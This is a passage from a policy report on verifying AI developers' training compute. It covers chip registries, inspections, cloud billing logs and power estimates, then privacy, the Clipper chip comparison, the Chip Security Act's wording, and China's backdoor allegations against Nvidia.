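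Inference is easier to repeat exactly. Baker and colleagues list six causes of mismatch and propose a remedy for each. Saving the random seeds lets the verifier reproduce deliberate randomness. In some mixture-of-experts models, a request's route through the model depends on the other requests in its batch, so the verifier has to repeat the whole batch. Integer arithmetic avoids most of the rounding problem. Hardware faults are rare enough that the verifier can repeat a calculation that fails.

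Training may also be exactly repeatable on suitable equipment. Google DeepMind used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its first Gemini models. Requiring every GPU cluster to be deterministic would probably slow training.

### Rented chips and divided runs

Re-running declared work doesn't help find the 5,000 missing chips. The operator may be renting them from cloud companies, in which case an accurate list of the chips it owns would still leave out a fifth of its training compute.

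Cloud providers' billing logs can fill this gap. Rahman and Tajdari quote Heim and colleagues, who see providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers".

But each provider may see only part of the run. If the operator divided its extra 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four providers, each would see about 4.3 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's threshold. A verifier that combined all four logs could find the total, but only if enough of the providers recognised training on their own machines, the condition that Seferis and Fist's argument depends on. The verifier would count 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, if three of the four recognised it, but only 8.5 × 10²⁴, which is below it, if two did. The providers would also need to know that their four customers were the same operator, which is difficult if the accounts are in different names.

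To make small groups of chips less useful for large training runs, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators arrange their chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer text requests, but couldn't exchange training results with other pods quickly enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could check the wiring in person and with cameras, without seeing the operator's code.

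This would greatly reduce the number of chip-hours that need detailed checks. But the limits might also block permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. They would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

### Other ways chips go missing

The missing chips may belong to a subsidiary or business partner. Baker and colleagues count chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them, even if they are in many places. A reporting rule based on control would work better here than one based on the name on the invoice. The auditor would still have to find out who controls the chips, and financial accounts can help. At the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 5,000 chips would cost $150 million. An auditor should notice a purchase of that size in a group's accounts, but it would not appear there if an outside partner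 paid for the chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. The maker's sales records show the first buyer, but not anyone who later buys the chips without the maker's knowledge. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under US export controls, and the unproven allegations about Megaspeed also concern diversion. If the first buyer can't produce the chips when an official asks, the verifier learns that they are missing but not who has them. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be difficult to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. Smuggling probably matters less when checking a US developer, which can buy chips openly.

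Chips that can't attest still count towards the total. An A100 can't produce the signed proof that an H100 can, so the verifier has to rely on serial numbers and physical inspection. The accounts must also use the right peak rate for each model. By Nvidia's figures, an A100 has about a third of an H100's peak 16-bit rate, so the operator would need nearly 16,000 A100s to match the missing 5,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

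The verifier needs separate lists for other makers' chips. A company that designs chips for its own data centres may have no sales records for them, but the factory that made them will have production records. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so counting chips as they leave the factory could cover several makers at once.

### What registries and inspections can add

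A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. In Scher and Thiergart's version, data-centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator and update the entries after a sale. The regulator could then compare an operator's report with the registry, chipmakers' sales records and cloud providers' inventories.

New chips would be much easier to register than old ones. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of them in 2024. The optional list in the Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. A domestic registry would need its own legal basis, and for older chips it would depend heavily on owners reporting them.

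Inspectors can check that registered chips exist by choosing some from the registry and asking to see them. To find unregistered chips, they have to choose chips from the racks and look each one up in the registry. If 5,000 of the 25,000 chips in a building were unregistered, a random sample of 20 from the racks would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. Neither method would find the 5,000 chips if they were in a different building.

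A verifier can look for other buildings using satellite images, planning documents and suppliers' records. Satellite images can show data centres under construction, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most have no AI chips. Satellite images are therefore more useful for choosing where to inspect than for counting chips.

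### Estimating the number of chips from site power

Electricity use gives another rough check on the number of chips in a building. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight chips, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The operator's 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 such servers and draw at most 25.5 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling and other equipment. With 25,000 chips, the maximum would be about 31.9 MW.

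Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips in a building, but a meter on the servers shows a steady 30 MW. Even if every server is drawing its maximum power, the building must contain at least 23,500 chips, so the declared number can't be right. This assumes that all the servers are of the same type and that the meter covers nothing else.

A reading of 25 MW is harder to interpret. About 19,600 chips would draw that much with their servers at maximum rated power, but servers usually draw less. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 25 MW would power 25,000 chips, so the 5,000 missing chips could be in the declared building without making its power use look unusual.

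Measuring power for the whole site adds more uncertainty because the total includes cooling, lighting, storage and ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues also note that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could use site power to detect a building with twice the declared number of busy chips, but the measurement is too imprecise to confirm an inventory to within a few thousand chips.

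### Combining the evidence in six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international agreements. They designed each layer to cover the whole problem, including undeclared chips and undeclared work on known chips. If one layer fails, the others may still detect a violation.

| Layer | What it would add | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the work | Current chips are unlikely to resist a determined state; replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion |
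| Taps on the network | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware; without sampling, each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 0.1 to 10 seconds |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Checks on declared work and total chip use | Technical problems remain; may need a sensor for every chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
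| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start soon; depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator hasn't agreed to provide | Already exists; other countries can't easily check it |

The last three layers are particularly useful for finding missing chips, because someone has to buy, install and maintain those chips. Large AI projects also involve many researchers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce these numbers, although people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

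Layers of verification add security only if they cover the same way of hiding compute. Suppose a verifier has a 99% chance of detecting hidden work on known chips but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared building. An operator that knows this will use the undeclared building. Baker and colleagues add that small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one, so each check may need a lower threshold than the rule sets.

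Scher and Thiergart also recommend combining methods and point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their estimates of how long each mechanism would take date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Inspectors identify and count chips | Less than 1 year |
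| Joint monitoring of equipment entering and leaving data centres | Less than 2 years |
| Timed replies from landmark servers | 2 to 4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips or packaging | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |

The methods that could find 5,000 missing chips soonest are therefore mostly paperwork and visits. Better chip security would make the evidence from known chips more reliable, but it would do little to help find chips already outside the registry.

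### What a domestic audit could use

Scher and Thiergart say that many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic regulation. A national regulator has some advantages over a foreign inspector. It can demand company records, enter buildings if the law allows, and punish false statements. It may also trust the chip maker, which would avoid some of the hardest technical problems that arise in an agreement between rivals.

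The regulator could start by excluding firms that don't have enough chips. At 60% utilisation, it takes about 5,300 H100s a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A firm with access to only 2,000, including rented ones, couldn't complete a run of that size within a year, so the regulator wouldn't need to examine its work in detail.

For larger firms, an auditor could build a list of chips from purchase records, cloud bills and financial accounts, then inspect a sample of the racks. The site's power use would provide a rough check on the list. Staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers could help uncover chips missing from these records. None of this requires a treaty, although an auditor would need local permission to inspect a data centre abroad. Using national intelligence or monitoring foreign chip factories would be much harder to justify or arrange for an ordinary audit.

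Re-running could also work domestically. The auditor might supervise while the operator repeats a few segments on its own cluster. This would be cheaper than building a trusted cluster, but the evidence would be weaker because the operator would control the machines. Before the training run began, the auditor would also have to tell the operator what to save. If the operator has already deleted the checkpoints and the data order, the auditor can't repeat the work and has to decide whether to count those chip-hours unchecked.

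## Privacy, trade secrets and the fear of backdoors

The checks described so far would give outsiders information that AI firms normally keep to themselves. Firms object that this would expose their plans and their customers' business. Security specialists warn that a compulsory reporting channel could give attackers a way into the chips. Governments and buyers outside the United States worry that Nvidia or the US government could see who is computing where. These objections often appear together in the debate over the Chip Security Act, but resolving one may not resolve the others.

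### What each kind of data reveals

A coarse location reveals the least. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing a chip's replies would show nothing about the customer's work and "not even where exactly the chip is". That is fair for one check on one chip, but every signed reply also identifies the chip, so whoever collects the replies can count a firm's chips in each region and see when it adds more. If 20,000 chips started replying from a part of Norway where the firm had none before, the collector would learn of a new data centre.

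Disclosing chip locations is a modest loss of secrecy for most commercial sites, since planning documents often already show large data centres. It matters more for military and intelligence sites. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could "broadcast sensitive locations".

A training total shows roughly what a firm spent on a run, but not the model's design. For the 20,000-chip run of 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model formula gives only the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The firm could have trained 500 billion parameters on about 23 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on about 11 trillion. A competitor who already knew one of the two numbers could calculate the other. Daily totals would reveal more, including when the run began, whether it stopped for a week and when it ended, which is a good clue to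 the release date.

Collecting the nine standard readings once a second from 20,000 chips would produce about 15.6 billion readings a day. None of them contains a prompt, a line of code or a model parameter, but they can still be informative. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's architecture and design settings from a GPU's magnetic field or from intercepted memory traffic. Other researchers did the same with a program on the same machine, using power and energy counters that any software could read. Nvidia evidently takes this risk seriously, because it switches off performance counters in confidential mode.

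The observers in those experiments were very close to the machine, and averaging removes much of the detail they relied on. If a training step takes about a second, an hourly average combines about 3,600 steps into one number. So "content-neutral" reasonably describes hourly totals for a whole cluster, but not detailed counters from each chip. That detail also makes the readings useful to a verifier. A method that can check a firm's claim about its model's size can also reveal that size to whoever holds the readings.

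Power measurements can also reveal more when they are taken closer to the chip. A meter on a whole building records the combined power use of many jobs, but it can show when a large training run is under way. If the power dips once per step and each step takes a second, its readings can also be used to count the steps, about 8.6 million in 100 days. A sensor on a single chip's supply cable takes far more readings and might also pick up clues to the model's design.

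When the operator rents out its chips, the readings describe its customers' work, and those customers may not have agreed to an audit. Some countries' laws also restrict sending data abroad. Huizenga's June amendment would direct the Commerce Department to explain how its rules apply in such countries and to allow flexibility where local law requires it.

### Ways to show the auditor less

The simplest remedy is to report only coarse totals, as providers already do when they notify the European Commission. But an auditor who sees only the total can't compare it with chip-hours or energy use.

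Another remedy is to process detailed data on site. The sensor in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment took about 50 million readings in five seconds from a single chip. A computer in the data centre could reduce those readings to one label, such as "training", and send only the label to the auditor. The raw recording could stay in a sealed store for a fixed period in case of a dispute. Both sides would have to trust this computer, so the operator would want to inspect everything that leaves it, and the auditor would want proof that nobody had changed its program.

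Automated processing of this kind is still a design. If it relies on readings from the chips, it needs attested monitoring firmware, which Kimpson and colleagues say doesn't exist yet. An auditor can already do a low-tech version by reading a firm's records on its premises and taking away only the conclusions.

For some rules, a signed yes or no would be enough. Suppose a regulator only needs to know whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A program in the data centre would collect signed operation counts from the declared chips, add up those belonging to the run and compare the sum with the threshold. It would sign a message containing the answer, the dates and a nonce from the regulator. The regulator would check the signature and confirm that the agreed program had produced it, without seeing the total.

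The threshold has to be fixed in advance, because repeated questions would reveal the total. Ten well-chosen thresholds could narrow down a total anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP to within about 1%. A yes or no also leaves the regulator with little to check. If the answer for 20,000 H100s over 100 days were "below 10²⁵", the regulator could see that their average utilisation must have been under 6% and ask why. It wouldn't notice a total that was wrong by a third but on the same side of the threshold. No chip yet keeps the sealed counts that this scheme needs.

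Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Researchers have designed such proofs for inference, but Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding by Gong and colleagues that a "hollow" model can pass them with little compute. A valid proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the operator did the heavy computation it declared.

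Rules can also limit who keeps the data, for how long and for what purpose. Operators using Fleet Intelligence already choose how long the service stores their data. Huizenga's amendment would apply the confidentiality provision of existing export-control law, which restricts public release. The amendment sets no date for deleting the records, and restricting public release doesn't stop officials from using them for other purposes.

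### The Clipper Chip comparison

Even if nobody misused the data, attackers could exploit the channel that carries it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposes encryption backdoors, points out that American and allied organisations use the same chips that the Chip Security Act would cover. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could learn where government, military or infrastructure systems are. In the worst case, the attacker could use it to disrupt the chips or shut them down.

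Critics compare the proposal with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data. A built-in feature, the Law Enforcement Access Field, let the government read what users had encrypted. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center, and political support for it disappeared.

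The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could forge Clipper's access field, keeping the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center describes nearly the opposite, a flaw that let unauthorised people in. Blaze's finding makes Clipper a precedent for spoofing as well, in which a compulsory feature fails to give the government the information it was meant to provide.

Supporters reply that reporting a location is very different from holding a decryption key. CAIS Action Fund argues that location software couldn't read a chip's data or monitor its work. Nvidia could add the software through an update, using the authenticated channels that already carry attestation, whereas Clipper needed special hardware and a secret algorithm. This is a good answer to the comparison, because stolen location records would reveal where the chips are rather than let the thief listen to conversations,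 as a stolen Clipper key could.

It doesn't fully answer the security objection, because an attacker doesn't need a decryption key to exploit badly written firmware. The risk depends largely on what the channel can accept. A timing check needs only to accept a random number and return a signature, which leaves relatively little to attack, but a licensing system has to accept messages that control whether the chip works at all. Foster's plan for such licences, which he described in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), would create a much more attractive target than the location checks he supports now.

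According to AI Frontiers, supporters also reply that iPhones already have location features and can be disabled remotely if stolen. This example probably helps the critics more, since remote disabling is what they fear. It also leaves out the important difference that the phone's owner decides when to use the feature.

CAIS Action Fund likewise says that the chip's owner would control the location software. That should reassure owners who worry about intruders, but it makes the reports less useful to a verifier.

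### What the bill's wording rules out

CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. FDD Action (2026), another campaign group that supports the bill, said the version before the House committee in March would ensure that the required mechanisms did not affect how chips work.

The wording of the June amendment is weaker than either description. It says that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Commerce would have no duty to require a kill switch, but the sentence doesn't prohibit it from doing so. The amendment separately lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms it finds appropriate after a study. A court might decide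 that Congress didn't intend those to include kill switches, but the drafters didn't ban them outright, though they could easily have done so.

The protection for cybersecurity has also become slightly looser. Under the House Rules Committee draft of July 2025, Commerce did not have to require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June amendment exempts only mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it. But the amendment requires Commerce to consult security and privacy experts. Before requiring enhanced mechanisms, Commerce would also have to study whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost someone to defeat them.

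CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but neither the July draft nor the June amendment guarantees this. Both let Commerce verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The bill's supporters may be right that Commerce wouldn't receive a live feed, since neither text requires one.

### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

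Foreign governments may distrust American chips whatever the final law says. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could be used to track users or be disabled remotely. The regulator also demanded documentation, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government had lifted a restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier.

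Nvidia denied the allegation. In the company's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and cited Clipper as a warning. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official, which probably reassured US officials more than Chinese officials.

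CSIS describes claims about what such chips could do, but it mentions no test that found a backdoor in the H20. The regulator couldn't easily have confirmed Nvidia's denial either, because most of the firmware is closed. The regulator may also have had a political motive, since suspicion of American chips helps China's own chip industry.

Nvidia distinguishes hidden hardware controls from software that users control. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that the second kind "are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description well when it was optional. It fits less clearly now that Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to run it, although the agent still can't change a chip's settings. TRT World reported that Nvidia's work on location checks had drawn criticism in Beijing before the company released the service.

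### Would buyers choose untracked chips?

Customers who fear American monitoring may buy from suppliers outside the US. CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral alternatives, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds Chinese firms to the list. CSIS compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. Those countries also objected to the cost, so it's unclear from this example how much the software mattered.

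CSIS also says that Clipper damaged American firms' reputations and reduced their sales, but gives no figure. If only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, few products can have lost customers directly because of it. Any wider loss would have come from general distrust of American technology, and would be much harder to measure.

Nobody has separated the effect of tracking on Nvidia's sales in China from the effects of other causes. In August 2026 the company put its revenue from Chinese data centres near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there between August and October by selling less advanced models, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China. US export restrictions limited what Nvidia could sell there, and analysts doubted that Chinese authorities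 would let companies buy even the chips that Washington allowed.

CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would increase exports, because officials who fear smuggling could allow sales to trusted buyers in a region where they might otherwise block all sales. Huizenga's amendment partly supports this argument. Under it, Commerce would recommend where export controls could be relaxed for chips with security mechanisms, though a recommendation wouldn't guarantee any sales.

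Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 may provide better evidence. If the foreign cloud companies that now have to run Fleet Intelligence start ordering fewer Nvidia chips than similar companies that don't have to, the critics will have a measured effect to cite. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

### Who would hold the data

Under the new requirement, readings from the affected foreign cloud companies go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs itself, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A supplier that can see how busy a customer's chips are has an advantage when negotiating the next order.

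Reports differ on who would present the evidence to the US government. TecnoAndroid describes customers using the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes Nvidia doing the verification. Customers who present the evidence themselves could see what officials receive, but if Nvidia does the verification, it might share data about a customer with officials directly.

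| Who runs the checks | What they would hold | Main advantage | Main risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Identities, estimated country and activity readings | The system already works | The maker learns about its customers' business | In use as Fleet Intelligence |
| Government | A list of chips, locations and users | It can compare firms and punish false reports | Foreign buyers fear surveillance, and one leak exposes many firms | Optional under the Chip Security Act |
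| Independent organisation | Reply times and chip identities | It has no chips to sell | Someone has to fund it and check its work | Proposed by CSET |

An independent organisation looks best for privacy, but both sides would need to trust it. CSET proposes that the US export-control agency certify the organisation that runs the landmark servers, and a Chinese or even a European customer might not consider such an organisation independent. Nvidia would also remain involved, because a verifier has to check with Nvidia's service that a chip's certificate is still valid. Nvidia could learn from those queries which chips someone is checking, and when.

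To protect firms' privacy, the independent organisation could store reply times under code numbers while the regulator kept the list that matches those numbers to firms. Neither could tell which reply times belonged to which firm unless a check failed and they combined their records.

### Which objections apply to a domestic audit

Disclosure is a bigger problem for a domestic audit than for export tracking. An export official only needs to know that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, but an auditor checking a firm's reported training compute needs chip-hours, some measure of the work done and evidence of what kind of work it was. The firm can reasonably ask for on-site review, a short storage period and a ban on passing the data to other agencies. It has a weaker case for withholding the compute total when the law already requires it to report it.

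The strength of the security objection depends on how the auditor collects evidence. Purchase records, inspections and external power meters need no new code on the chips. If future chips keep signed counts, a technician could collect them on site without connecting the cluster to the internet. An audit never needs to switch a chip off, so the fear of kill switches is relevant to the debate over export enforcement and licensing instead.

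Distrust of the US government matters less when an American regulator audits an American firm in Texas. It could matter more if a European regulator relied on Nvidia's service to check a European developer, because the evidence would depend on a company under US jurisdiction. The worry that Nvidia would learn too much about its customers applies wherever the chipmaker runs the checks.

The argument about lost sales applies almost entirely to export tracking. A buyer can avoid the Chip Security Act by choosing chips that US export rules don't cover, but switching chips doesn't avoid a compute-reporting rule. A developer that trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP on Huawei chips would still have to notify the EU, and might well face more inspections because less signed evidence is available from those chips.
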